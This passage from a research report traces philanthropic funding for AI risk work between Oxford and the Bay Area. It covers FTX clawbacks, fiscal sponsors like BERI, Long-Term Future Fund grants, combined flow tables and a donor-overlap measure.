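Zero is the right net figure for 2022 but perhaps not for earlier years. The estate also seems to have had possible claims over gifts from 2018 and 2019, which the announcement doesn't cover.

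The repayment can also distort another donor's total. Effective Ventures said that the settlement money came either from FTX originally or from donors who knew about and supported this use. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the American settlement. If so, some of the money that Open Philanthropy's database lists as grants to Effective Ventures went on to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy's $11,425,000 general support grant of December 2022 is an obvious candidate because it came a month after the bankruptcy, but no public record connects it to the settlement, which came about a year later. This report keeps the grant in Open Philanthropy's total, with a note.

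### The Charity Commission's inquiry

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into the British charity on 19 December 2022. One of the charity's trustees was chief executive of its donor, the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to the foundation's Future Fund.

The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after FTX collapsed. The charity still held £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money, close to the full amount it later returned. It set the money aside and obtained National Crime Agency clearance, which protects organizations that handle suspect funds from money laundering charges. The two trustees with FTX roles took no part in decisions about the bankruptcy, and both later resigned.

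The inquiry was more critical of how the charity had worked before the collapse. The two trustees' double roles made it unclear when they were acting for the charity and when for the FTX Foundation. Until October 2022, the month before the bankruptcy, trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts of interest when they joined the board. The charity also failed to follow or regularly review its financial policies as its income grew. But the Charity Commission found no evidence that conflicts over FTX money had gone unmanaged, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

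Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report as a finding of no wrongdoing, which is fair, but the report also criticized the charity's controls. The inquiry covered only the British charity, which had received about 16% of the FTX money. The American charity received the rest. A law firm that Effective Ventures hired examined both charities' relationship with FTX and found no evidence that anyone at either charity had known about the fraud, but Effective Ventures hasn't published the details.

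### Lightcone, which returned about half

Lightcone's listed grant was for $2 million, but Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, put its FTX grants at about $4 million, all paid in 2022 through CFAR, its fiscal sponsor at the time. The fund may have approved the other $2 million after June, or the money may have come from another part of FTX.

FTX also paid a $1 million deposit on a property Lightcone was buying. Habryka said that Lightcone never owned this money, and that the company holding it was due to return it at about the time FTX failed. The sale closed on 4 November, a week before the bankruptcy, and by then nobody at FTX was available to take the deposit back. The estate still included the deposit in its claim. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024) reported that the claim was for $4.9 million, close to the grants and the deposit combined.

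According to Lightcone's Habryka, the grants paid mostly for shared offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which would make the headline misleading. This report counts the $4 million as grants and leaves out the deposit, which was closer to a short loan.

Unlike the British charity, Lightcone had spent almost all its FTX money by the time of the collapse. It offered the estate about $700,000, and the estate refused. The estate sued CFAR and two Lightcone companies on 13 May 2024, according to PacerMonitor's copy of the court docket, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The claim was for "fraudulent transfer", which refers to the conduct of the company that made the payment, so it doesn't imply that Lightcone committed fraud.

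The two sides settled within months. In its November 2024 fundraising post, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone reported that it had returned around half of its FTX funding and spent another 15% on legal fees. On $4 million of grants, that leaves a net figure of about $2 million, including about $600,000 that went to legal fees rather than research or events.

Tallinn and SFC, an organization related to SFF, supplied $1.7 million for the settlement, partly as an advance. In return, Tallinn planned to pay Lightcone only half of what SFF's process later recommended he give it, until he had withheld $1.29 million. If SFF's list shows the full recommendations, it overstates his later payments to Lightcone by up to that amount.

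### Why the announced list overstates the flow

| Recipient | Announced | Received in 2022 | Returned | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures, both charities | At least $14,640,000 | $26,786,503 | $26,786,503 | $0 |
| Lightcone | $2,000,000 | About $4 million | About $2 million | About $2 million |

The fund's list shows at least $16.6 million in grants to these two recipients, about eight times what they kept. Lightcone's announced and net figures match only by coincidence, because the list omitted about as much money as Lightcone later returned.

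Large grants on the list are the most likely to need correcting. *FTX Examiner Report*, a post by Open Philanthropy's legal team, quotes a court-appointed examiner's finding that FTX's lawyers pursued the largest donations first and decided that the smallest would cost more to recover than they were worth. CEA's charity gave back millions. If the fund paid the student's $7,500 for a summer at FHI, the student probably kept it.

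By May 2024 the estate had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them, and Effective Ventures probably accounts for more than a third of that. Subtracting the $70 million from the $132 million on the list would be a mistake because the repayments cover gifts from the whole FTX group, whereas the list covers one fund and includes business investments, such as $10 million in a vaccine company. Comparing grants and repayments for each recipient takes longer but avoids this mismatch.

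### Which side of the Atlantic

This report classifies money by where the donor lives. Bankman-Fried lived in the Bahamas in 2022, so a grant to Oxford would cross the Atlantic and a grant to Berkeley would not. Calling the Oxford grants American money would suggest a link to Californian wealth that his location doesn't support.

The company's own location isn't much more informative. FTX's leaders decided to leave Hong Kong in late 2020 and hired a consultant to compare possible new locations, partly by how loosely each country regulated cryptocurrency, according to the court examiner's *FTX Examiners Initial Report* (2024). FTX had moved to the Bahamas by May 2021, but it also ran an American exchange.

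Tracing which account paid each grant would also be difficult. One accounting firm kept the books for dozens of FTX companies using small-business software. The *FTX Examiners Initial Report* describes this software as inadequate for the billions of dollars involved.

The donor's home may not show where the grant money came from. Prosecutors said that FTX had used stolen customer money, and its customers lived in many countries. If some of the grants came out of their deposits, that money didn't belong to the named donor, and nobody can say which customer's money went to Oxford and which to Berkeley.

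The spreadsheet therefore lists FTX's home as "unplaced" and gives its grants no direction. They still count as common-donor funding, but at the net amount rather than the announced amount. For Effective Ventures, the largest Oxford-linked recipient, the net amount is zero, so the choice of direction makes no difference. Lightcone's $2 million is the only sizable confirmed amount, and it would not count as crossing the Atlantic even if the spreadsheet listed the Bahamas as the donor's home.

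## Tracing grants through fiscal sponsors and regranting funds

The FTX estate's lawsuit named CFAR because CFAR, as Lightcone's fiscal sponsor, had received Lightcone's grants. Many grants for Oxford go through Californian charities in the same way. SFF's donors awarded $5,424,000 for Oxford recipients, excluding matching pledges, and $3,292,000 of that went to BERI or Lightcone.

Money has also gone from Oxford to California. Between 2018 and 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of donations that CEA hosted, gave at least $1.26 million in grants to recipients in the Bay Area. These grants are the main evidence of any direct flow from Oxford, although several of the fund's grantmakers worked for Californian organizations.

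### Why donors use an intermediary

Under US income tax law, donors can generally deduct a gift only if it goes to a charity organized in the United States, which gives American donors a reason to give to one. A Californian who gives directly to the University of Oxford usually gets no deduction, but the same gift to a Berkeley charity qualifies.

Many foreign universities raise tax-deductible donations in the United States through an American "friends of" charity. Oxford's is Americans for Oxford, in New York. Donors can say which institute they prefer, but the charity has to make the final decision, because a gift that an American charity merely forwards abroad isn't deductible.

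Foundations can give abroad, but with more paperwork. To avoid a penalty tax, a private foundation usually has to either supervise the grant or obtain an equivalency determination. Supervising the grant means checking the recipient, signing an agreement on how it will use the money, and collecting reports. An equivalency determination is a finding that the foreign body would qualify as a public charity if it were American. Similar rules cover donor-advised funds, including the one SFF uses.

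Some entries in SFF's list reflect these rules. A 2023 grant of $269,000 is marked "Equivalency Determination" next to the receiving charity's name. SFF reports that its donor-advised fund gave $40,000 to the University of Cambridge for a research center on existential risk in the third quarter of 2019. The next quarter it gave the same center $50,000, this time through Cambridge in America, the university's "friends of" charity.

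Americans for Oxford doesn't appear in SFF's list. It could still have handled some of Open Philanthropy's grants, since Open Philanthropy's database often lists the institute rather than the organization that received the payment.

Tax probably matters less to Tallinn, who lives in Estonia, than to an American donor. Convenience may matter more. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Final Report* says the institute had to exchange the 308 emails after both the funder and the university had approved the grant. From 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy also froze FHI's fundraising and hiring. A charity outside the university could keep hiring people to help.

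Open Philanthropy gave a similar reason for funding BERI. It thought universities often found it hard to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support. A later grant description, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — University Collaboration Program*, says some of BERI's services would be "difficult or impossible" to get through normal university channels.

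### What BERI does for universities

In its proposal to Open Philanthropy, BERI (2017) offered to hire contractors for researchers at short notice, usually after a trial of about two months. The jobs included programming, illustration and event planning. When CHAI held a workshop outside normal working hours, for example, the university had no staff available, so BERI hired an event coordinator.

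Intermediaries have their own costs. BERI requested $403,890 for a year and a half, with 40% for its core operations and the rest for CHAI's contractors. BERI was a few months old at the time, so the share spent on operations may have fallen as it grew. Universities also take part of many grants for overheads such as buildings and administration. A donor would need to compare the intermediary's share with the university's to know which route left more money for research.

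The researchers who use BERI seem to value it. In a survey BERI ran in January 2022, they reported that 35% of the projects it helped with would not have happened otherwise. They thought another 54% would have gone ahead, but more slowly or by taking more of their own time. Only 28 of the 58 people BERI contacted replied, and all of them had been getting free help, so these figures probably overstate BERI's effect.

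BERI hoped from the start to have FHI as a client. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, then FHI's director of research, wrote in support of the 2017 proposal that Oxford might benefit from working with BERI as it grew. In 2021 Tallinn and McCaleb gave BERI $495,000 for its collaboration with FHI. BERI later listed Oxford among the universities it had given support worth over $6 million in total.

SFF's entries don't itemize what the $495,000 paid for. If BERI paid a web developer in California to work on an FHI project, some of the money stayed in the state. The count still places that money in Oxford because the research was there, but it would be more accurate to describe it as spent to support Oxford research than as sent to Oxford.

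### Into Oxford through Berkeley

The table sorts SFF's Oxford money by the charity that received it, leaving out matching pledges.

| Receiving charity | For | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| BERI | Oxford China Policy Lab | $2,357,000 |
| BERI | FHI, including GovAI while it was part of FHI | $765,000 |
| Lightcone | Macrostrategy Research Initiative, 2024 | $170,000 |
| CEA or Effective Ventures | GovAI and Wytham Abbey | $788,000 |
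| GovAI's American charity | GovAI | $612,000 |
| The university or its Development Trust Fund | FHI and the AI Governance Initiative | $559,000 |
| The recipients' own organizations | Macrostrategy Research Initiative (2025), Forethought and the Future of Humanity Foundation | $173,000 |

Excluding matching pledges, the three rows for BERI and Lightcone make up 61% of the total, while the university and its trust fund received only about a tenth. With pledges included, the BERI and Lightcone rows make up $3,737,000 of $6,839,000, or 55%.

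Most of the Berkeley share comes from one small group, the Oxford China Policy Lab. Without it, BERI and Lightcone would have received 30% of the remaining money. The Berkeley share therefore doesn't show that donors to Oxford generally prefer a Californian charity.

The choice of route greatly affects comparisons between the two places. If these three rows counted as Bay Area money, SFF's ratio would rise from almost eight to one in the Bay Area's favor to about 21 to one.

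Open Philanthropy used the same route as SFF's donors. In 2020, it paid a $450,000 grant to GovAI through BERI to support visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. Including that grant, BERI received at least $3,572,000 for Oxford work.

None of this is a direct flow from Berkeley to Oxford, since the donors had already chosen the Oxford groups. BERI could have created one by using its general support to help researchers at Oxford. According to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, by July 2022 BERI had received more than $7 million from Tallinn and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, partly as general support. BERI's accounts are the place to look for such spending, and this report counts it as zero until someone finds it.

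### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations from many people, and a small team of managers decides who gets the money. It belongs to EA Funds, a project of the charity Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), formerly named CEA. The charity's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) lists its main office as Trajan House in Oxford, where FHI and GPI also had offices.

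Tallinn is one of the Long-Term Future Fund's donors. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) reports that it spent $1.4 million in 2020, hoped to spend $3 million to $8 million in 2021, and had asked SFF for $1 million to $1.5 million toward that. SFF lists three gifts from Tallinn to the fund, totaling $2,784,000: $675,000 and $1,417,000 in 2021, and $692,000 in 2023.

A payment from the fund to Berkeley counts as direct flow only if the Oxford charity controlled the money, and there is good evidence that it did. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), CEA did not approve two grants that the managers had recommended. It rejected a $20,000 grant to prevent burnout because the application didn't meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, then rejected a revised application as outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor took on the other grant, $28,000 for copies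 of a novel as prizes at mathematics competitions, before CEA had decided.

CEA could reject grants, but it didn't usually pick the recipients. In 2018 the fund had a single manager, Nick Beckstead, who referred readers to Open Philanthropy's write-ups for his opinions of the grantees. Five people wrote the report on grants made through July 2021. At least three worked for Bay Area organizations: Asya Bergal at Open Philanthropy, Oliver Habryka at Lightcone and Evan Hubinger at MIRI. The grants moved money from an Oxford charity to California, but they are poor evidence that people in Oxford were directing research in California.

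The money may not have started in Oxford, either. During the April 2019 round, the fund's managers received an unexpected donation of about $715,000 from a donor they didn't name. Effective Ventures' British charity gets most of its income from Open Philanthropy, but that doesn't show how much of this fund's money came from San Francisco.

### Coding the grants by place

Beckstead gave out everything left in the Long-Term Future Fund before he stepped down. *July 2018* (Beckstead, 2018) lists four recipients, with MIRI receiving more than half the money. The managers who replaced him made five smaller grants totaling $95,500, the largest of which was $40,000 to MIRI (Long-Term Future Fund, *November 2018*, 2018). The latest of the five reports coded here is *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021).

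| Report | Total | Bay Area | Oxford, or the fund's own charity | Elsewhere | Unplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | $917,002 | $663,015 (72%) | $253,987 | – | – |
| November 2018 | $95,500 | $50,000 (52%) | – | $4,500 | $41,000 |
| April 2019 | $875,150 | $276,250 (32%) | – | $117,900 | $481,000 |
| May 2021 | $1,650,795 | $108,000 (7%) | $309,869 | $312,481 | $920,445 |
| July 2021 | $982,469 | $161,440 (16%) | $181,950 | $429,340 | $209,739 |
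| **Total** | **$4,520,916** | **$1,258,705 (28%)** | **$745,806** | **$864,221** | **$1,652,184** |

The Bay Area column includes only grants with clear evidence that the work was done there. The unplaced column covers grants without a confirmed location, most of them to individuals. If all the unplaced grants funded work in the Bay Area, the Bay Area's share would be 64%, so the true share is between 28% and 64%.

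The actual figure is probably well above the minimum. In the April 2019 round, for example, three independent researchers received $30,000 each, and researchers at MIRI, in Berkeley, were to assess their work. The grantees may well have lived nearby, but the assessors' location doesn't prove it.

MIRI received $578,994 across the five reports and CFAR $324,021, together 72% of the confirmed Bay Area money. MIRI announced the largest of these grants as a rounded $489,000. The remaining money includes $150,000 for Nick Hay, a visiting scholar at CHAI, and $60,000 each for Ought and a Stanford group that received its grant through BERI.

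Award lists need checking because grants can be declined or reduced. Dan Hendrycks, who went on to run the Center for AI Safety, was to receive $10,000 for a competition to build better measures of happiness. According to a later note, he didn't take the grant, so the Bay Area column omits it. In the same report, the managers cut a $572,000 grant for a forecasting tournament to $200,000 because another donor had covered the rest.

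The Oxford column is larger than one might expect from the fund's reputation as a backer of Berkeley. It includes $250,000 for one doctoral student in computer science, who was not a British citizen and had few other sources of funding after Brexit. GovAI received $177,000 to set itself up outside the university, including three months' salary for the person doing that work. The July 2018 figure covers CEA and 80,000 Hours, both projects of the charity that hosted the fund, so that money stayed within the charity.

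The confirmed Bay Area share fell from 52% in the 2018 and 2019 reports to 10% in the 2021 reports. By then, the fund had shifted from large grants for established organizations toward smaller grants for students and independent researchers, whose locations are harder to identify. If every 2021 grant with an unknown location was for work in the Bay Area, the share that year would have been 53%, so it is possible, though unlikely, that the actual share did not fall.

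University rules also affected where the fund's money went. In 2018 Beckstead wanted grantees to use it to save their staff time, for instance by paying for childcare or better electronics. He thought university regulations would get in the way, so he didn't consider university groups, including FHI and CHAI. MIRI and CFAR could accept the money because they were independent charities, so these rules helped send it to Berkeley. Similar restrictions led donors to send Oxford's money through BERI.

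Two of the Bay Area grants, $26,250 for a meeting on biological risks and $11,440 for a study of how long laws last, weren't for AI risk. Without them, the confirmed direct flow from Oxford to the Bay Area is $1,221,015. The grants to CFAR and the Stanford group, which total $384,021, are labeled "mixed". The whole flow is about 1% of what Open Philanthropy gave the main Bay Area organizations.

### Counting each dollar once

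Bergal and colleagues reported receiving $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF, the same gift that appears in SFF's list. Adding that gift to all the grants in their report gives $1,657,469, but only $982,469 reached the people doing the work.

Researchers can avoid double counting by recording each dollar once, at the point where someone chose the final recipient. When a grant passes through a fiscal sponsor, the original donor made that choice, so the total includes the donor's award and excludes the sponsor's onward payment. A regranting fund's managers choose the recipients themselves, so the total includes the fund's grants and excludes the gift to the fund.

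CEA needs both treatments, because it received money from Tallinn in both roles in 2021.

| Tallinn's gift to CEA | CEA's role | What to enter |
|---|---|---|
| $1,898,000 for the Alpenglow Group, a London think tank | Fiscal sponsor | Tallinn's award, placed in London |
| $591,000 for GovAI | Fiscal sponsor | Tallinn's award, placed in Oxford |
| $2,092,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund | Regranting | Each of the fund's grants, placed where the grantee works |

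Counting all $4,581,000 as Oxford funding would overstate what Tallinn gave for work there by nearly $4 million. Leaving out the gifts to the fund would hide his support for it, so they belong in a separate spreadsheet column for money that the recipient will pass on.

The rule omits the original donor. Hay's grant, for example, can't be traced to a particular donor because the fund mixes everyone's donations. Tallinn gave to the fund, and Andrew Critch, one of Hay's advisers at CHAI, had helped design the process that recommended Tallinn's gift, but this connection doesn't show whose money Hay received. An analyst could assign Tallinn a share of every grant in proportion to his share of the fund's income. If he had provided a third of it, $50,000 of Hay's $150,000 would count as his. This is reasonable for a rough estimate of common-donor funding if the fund's income for the year is known.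 Otherwise, the donor column should be marked "pooled".

Reimbursements between funders can cause double counting even when neither regrants the other's money. In early 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave David Krueger, an AI researcher at Cambridge, $200,000 for a new laboratory. The fund's managers expected SFF to support him too, so they arranged for the first $120,000 of any SFF money to be returned to the fund. SFF then recommended $1,000,000. If that figure includes the repayment, Krueger's group received $1,080,000 from the two funders, not the $1,200,000 total of their listed grants. This grant doesn't affect the count of flows between Oxford and the Bay Area, but the same arrangement could easily apply to one that does.

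### Where the trail ends

The fund's reports become less complete after mid-2021, when its managers let grantees decide whether to have a public write-up. Even before that, the fund made some grants anonymously and referred some applicants to private donors, who didn't have to publish anything. In the May 2021 report, two such referrals were worth $120,000.

About three-quarters of Tallinn's money for the fund came in SFF rounds after the period these five reports cover. Later reports could extend the count, but they may omit grantees who preferred privacy, and those grantees may not be spread evenly between places.

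Tallinn's $692,000 gift in 2023 went to Effective Ventures' American charity. Until December 2022, the British charity legally controlled the American one as its sole member, so grants from either could reasonably count as Oxford's. Since then, a grant from the American charity to a Berkeley group has been a payment between two American organizations. For later years, the direct flow from Oxford should include only grants that the British charity paid.

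Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) spent £11.8 million on grants in the year to June 2024 and £13.4 million in the following year, according to its accounts. These totals cover all its grantmaking, including work on global poverty and animal welfare, so the amount that went to AI risk groups in the Bay Area must be much smaller. In 2025 EA Funds was preparing to leave the charity and merge with CEA, so anyone tracing more recent grants should also search for CEA.

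## Adding up the flows in each direction

American donors have given about $62.6 million to Oxford for AI risk and related work. Tallinn, the only sizable European donor in the records, has given about $36.3 million to the Bay Area. Far less money has moved directly between Oxford and the Bay Area. The Long-Term Future Fund, run by an Oxford charity, paid about $1.2 million to Bay Area recipients, and the count includes no payments from Bay Area organizations to Oxford ones.

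### The combined table

The amounts are awards, in millions of dollars. They exclude matching pledges and gifts to regranting funds, and they include FTX money only where the recipient kept it.

| Funder | Donor's home | Oxford institutes | Oxford-linked | Bay Area | Crossing the Atlantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | California | 47.0 | 14.4 | 117.4 | 61.4 eastward |
| Moskovitz, through SFF | California | 0 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 1.2 eastward |
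| Tallinn, with SFF's donor-advised fund | Estonia | 1.1 | 2.6 | 36.3 | 36.3 westward |
| Other SFF sources | Unplaced | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | – |
| FTX Future Fund | Unplaced | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | – |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Pooled, paid from Oxford | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 westward, direct |
| **Total** | | **48.3** | **19.0** | **161.9** | |

The Oxford-linked column covers GovAI, the Oxford China Policy Lab and several smaller groups. It also includes $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy for shared offices and the AI Safety Communications Centre. It excludes general grants to CEA and Effective Ventures, which fall under the wide rule below.

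More money went from the Bay Area to Oxford than the other way, but this reflects where the donors live rather than a preference for Oxford. Overall, the Bay Area received 2.4 times as much as Oxford. Open Philanthropy gave the Bay Area nearly twice what it gave Oxford, but its Bay Area grants came from within California and so don't count as transatlantic flows.

The westward figure depends on classifying Tallinn by where he lives. If he were counted as an American donor because of his stake in Anthropic, the westward figure would fall to zero and the eastward figure would rise to $66.3 million.

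### How large the direct flow could be

The $1.2 million comes from five of the Long-Term Future Fund's reports, which cover $4.5 million of grants. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a tally last updated in January 2025, puts the fund's spending since 2017 at about $20 million. In the five reports, 28% of the money went to confirmed Bay Area recipients, but in the 2021 reports only 10% did. Applying those two rates to the rest of the $20 million gives a total direct flow of $2.8 million to $5.6 million. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of what American donors gave Oxford.

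Anyone can check that guess against EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which lists 1,591 grants from this fund and its three sister funds from 2017 to 2025 and can be downloaded as one file. Most of the work would be finding out where each grantee lived and which charity paid.

Some of the direct flow probably came from San Francisco originally. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the fund's income in 2022. If it supplied the same share in earlier years, nearly $500,000 of the $1.2 million went from San Francisco to Oxford and back. To avoid double counting, the table leaves out Open Philanthropy's gifts to the fund's parent, such as the $5,026,513 that Open Philanthropy lists for EA Funds in December 2023.

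The best candidate for a direct flow in the other direction, from the Bay Area to Oxford, is the $200,000 that a Manifund regrantor gave Forethought. Manifund isn't among the Bay Area organizations in the table, but the Long-Term Future Fund isn't among the Oxford recipients either. If Manifund is treated as Californian, the direct flow in this direction is $200,000.

### The narrow and wide totals

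The narrow rule counts only university institutes on the Oxford side. It subtracts known repayments and the $1.29 million that Tallinn planned to withhold from Lightcone's later grants in return for helping with its FTX settlement. The wide rule counts every Oxford-linked organization with a recorded amount and treats matching pledges as if the recipients had earned them in full.

| Flow, in millions of dollars | Narrow | Main | Wide |
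|---|---|---|---|
| American donors to Oxford | 47.0 | 62.6 | 127.3 |
| Tallinn to the Bay Area | 35.0 | 36.3 | 42.1 |
| Direct, Oxford to the Bay Area | 0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Direct, Bay Area to Oxford | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The narrow direct flow is zero because the Long-Term Future Fund belonged to a charity, not the university. The wide figure adds the fund's two Bay Area grants that weren't for AI risk.

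The eastward total nearly triples between the narrow and wide rules, while the westward total grows by only a fifth. Some individual choices matter much more than others:

| Choice | Effect on the main total |
|---|---|
| Add general grants to CEA and Effective Ventures | $41.8 million more eastward |
| Add the grant for Wytham Abbey | $22.8 million more eastward |
| Leave out the Global Priorities Institute | $17.6 million less eastward |
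| Leave out GovAI's Open Philanthropy grants | $12.5 million less eastward |
| Add matching pledges | $5.8 million more westward |
| Add the AI Futures Project | $3.3 million more westward |

Mollie Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023) reports that Open Philanthropy gave CEA's charity $22,805,823 to buy and renovate Wytham Abbey. That is more than all its grants under FHI's name combined. But the money bought a building, which its owner can sell, so it's weaker evidence of support for research than a grant for salaries.

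The last row shows how much the totals depend on which organizations are listed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $3,345,000 from Tallinn between 2024 and 2026 for the AI Futures Project, one of the newer groups left off the Bay Area list. On the Oxford side, the wide total also omits Open Philanthropy's grants to 80,000 Hours.

Repayments to FTX don't change the total in either direction, because FTX's money isn't assigned to Oxford or the Bay Area. They do change how much Oxford received, and leaving out Effective Ventures' repayment would add $26.8 million to Oxford's wide total.

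Applying a narrow rule only to Oxford is also a little unfair, because CHAI is the only university body on the Bay Area list. If the comparison covered only university institutes, Oxford would lead by more than two to one, with $48.3 million against about $19.9 million for CHAI. The Bay Area's advantage comes almost entirely from independent nonprofits.

### Measuring donor overlap

Two places can receive very different amounts and still depend on the same donors. To measure this, take each donor's share of the recorded funding in Oxford and its share in the Bay Area, keep the smaller of the two, and add up the results:

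overlap = Σ min(share of Oxford's funding, share of the Bay Area's funding)

The overlap is 0 if the two places have no donor in common and 1 if every donor has the same share in both. If one donor provides 60% of the money in Oxford and 30% in the Bay Area, and no other donor gives in both places, the overlap is 0.3.

The calculation below treats Open Philanthropy's grants and Moskovitz's SFF grants as coming from one donor, although Good Ventures funds most, but not all, of Open Philanthropy's grants. The Oxford shares include both the institutes and the linked organizations.

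| Donor | Share in Oxford | Share in the Bay Area | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | 93.1% | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| Tallinn | 5.4% | 22.4% | 5.4% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| All others | 0.8% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| **Overlap** | | | **81.3%** |

The overlap is therefore 0.81. It is 0.78 under both the narrow and the wide rule, so the choices that nearly tripled the eastward flow hardly change the overlap. One couple provides most of the recorded money in both places, whichever organizations are counted.

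The measure is less robust to missing donors. The table began with funders already known to support this field in both places, which raises the measured overlap. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reports that in 2021 MIRI received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Neither gift is in the table. Adding both to the Bay Area's funding, and nothing to Oxford's, lowers the overlap to 0.73. A few more gifts of that size to the Bay Area alone would lower it much further.

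The measure also combines all the years. Much of Oxford's money went to FHI and the Global Priorities Institute, which have closed, so 0.81 describes the past decade better than it describes 2026. The measure also combines the organizations in each place, so Tallinn counts as a common donor even though SFF's list shows nothing from him for the Global Priorities Institute.

The score also cannot show how much control a donor has. It would be the same whether a donor picked every research project or sent a check and had no further involvement, and whether Moskovitz and Tallinn consulted each other about every grant or had never met.

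### Published tallies of AI safety funding

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts AI safety grants worldwide through 2024. It attributes about $336 million to Open Philanthropy, $53 million to SFF and $32 million to the FTX Future Fund.

In that period, Open Philanthropy gave the Oxford institutes and the main Bay Area organizations about $78 million in grants it filed under AI, less than a quarter of the $336 million. Counting every Open Philanthropy grant in the combined table, whatever its label, would raise the share to about two-fifths. SFF's share was about two-thirds. Geography therefore explains most of the difference between the overview's totals and these, and it matters much more for Open Philanthropy, which spread its AI grants more widely.

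The $53 million figure for SFF may also contain an error. The overview gives $325,000 as an example of funding for the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team in 2023, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $3,247,000. If the underlying data also uses the smaller number, the $53 million is about $2.9 million too low.

The overview gives FTX figures of about $20 million for February to June 2022 and $32 million for February to August. Longterm Wiki may have attached the later estimate to the earlier list, which would explain why its total for the Future Fund's AI grants was higher than the fund's own.

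The overview left out grants made after 1 August because many recipients had to return money received in the three months before the bankruptcy. That cutoff doesn't work for the recipients here, because Effective Ventures returned everything it had received from FTX that year and Lightcone returned about half.

Fortune (2025) reported a much larger estimate from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the groups campaigning for strict AI regulation. She estimated that Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried had together put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. The combined table adds up to $229 million.

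Most of that gap comes from a single gift. In a post saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt wrote that two earlier summaries, which totaled $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million received by the Future of Life Institute. Adding it brought her totals to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The overview mentions the same 2021 cryptocurrency gift but does not include it in its chart.

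Money given to the institute belongs in a total of what donors have committed to the cause, but not in a count of what has reached researchers, because the institute passes money on and may hold much of it for years. The combined table includes only $273,000 from the institute, as its share of two SFF grants.

### Tallies of effective altruism funding

Tallies of effective altruism funding also cover malaria nets and farm animals, so their totals should be far larger than those here. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) combined the databases of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, SFF and EA Funds, and added a summary figure for animal charities. It converted all amounts to 2025 dollars, so old grants look bigger than they do here. It also estimated full-year figures for 2025 from partial data, for example by doubling GiveWell's grants from the first six months.

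The new tally handles double counting differently from the 2022 tally. When Open Philanthropy and GiveWell both listed a grant, the new tally deleted Open Philanthropy's entry, while the 2022 tally deleted GiveWell's. Both methods are meant to count each dollar once, but the 2022 tally seems to have removed every GiveWell grant that Open Philanthropy helped fund, so it also left out other donors' contributions to those grants.

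Gleiberman spent four years reading what the effective altruism movement published online, collected more than 12,000 texts, and traced funding between its organizations. Her most relevant figure is the more than $44 million spent on properties for hosting events. These included Wytham Abbey, a guest house in Oxford, a hotel complex in Berkeley that Lightcone bought for about $16.5 million, and a castle outside Prague.

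That total covers purchases and the combined table covers awards, so adding them would count the Wytham money twice. The $22.8 million grant paid for the house, which cost about $19 million.

Gleiberman argues that effective altruism drew people in with appeals about global poverty and then steered some of them toward AI risk, which its leaders had cared about from the start. If she is right, general support for CEA was partly support for AI risk work, and the wide total of $127.3 million is better than the main total.

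She is partly right, because CEA's conferences and student groups did bring people into the field. But her evidence concerns what leaders wrote and how they recruited, and it can't show what share of a $23 million general grant paid for AI risk work. Some of CEA's recruits went on to work on animal welfare or global health. The main total therefore leaves CEA out, which understates how Oxford's AI risk community grew.

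### What every public record misses

Anonymous gifts are the hardest to correct for. MIRI's $15.6 million is visible because MIRI reported it. If a charity said nothing about such a gift, its accounts would show only a larger income figure. Small donors are similarly hard to trace. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* guesses that people who have taken Giving What We Can's pledge give about $1 million a year to AI safety.

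Gifts made directly to individuals can leave no public record, because no charity files a return for them. SFF's list includes a $16,000 scholarship top-up from Tallinn for the researcher Haydn Belfield because SFF's Initiative Committee recommended the gift. There is no equivalent list for donors who privately pay a researcher's rent in Berkeley or Oxford.

Company money is probably the largest gap, and it falls mainly on the Bay Area side. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated that four AI companies spent $32 million a year on their safety teams, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplied the number of safety staff by typical pay, then doubled the result to cover computing, offices and other costs. OpenAI and Anthropic, both in San Francisco, accounted for more than half of the total. The estimate dates from when Anthropic had 164 employees, so it is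 surely far too low for 2026.

None of this is philanthropy, so it doesn't belong in the table, but it makes safety research in the Bay Area less dependent on Moskovitz and Tallinn than it appears from the donor shares. Oxford has no comparable AI company, though the university and government research grants pay for some related work.

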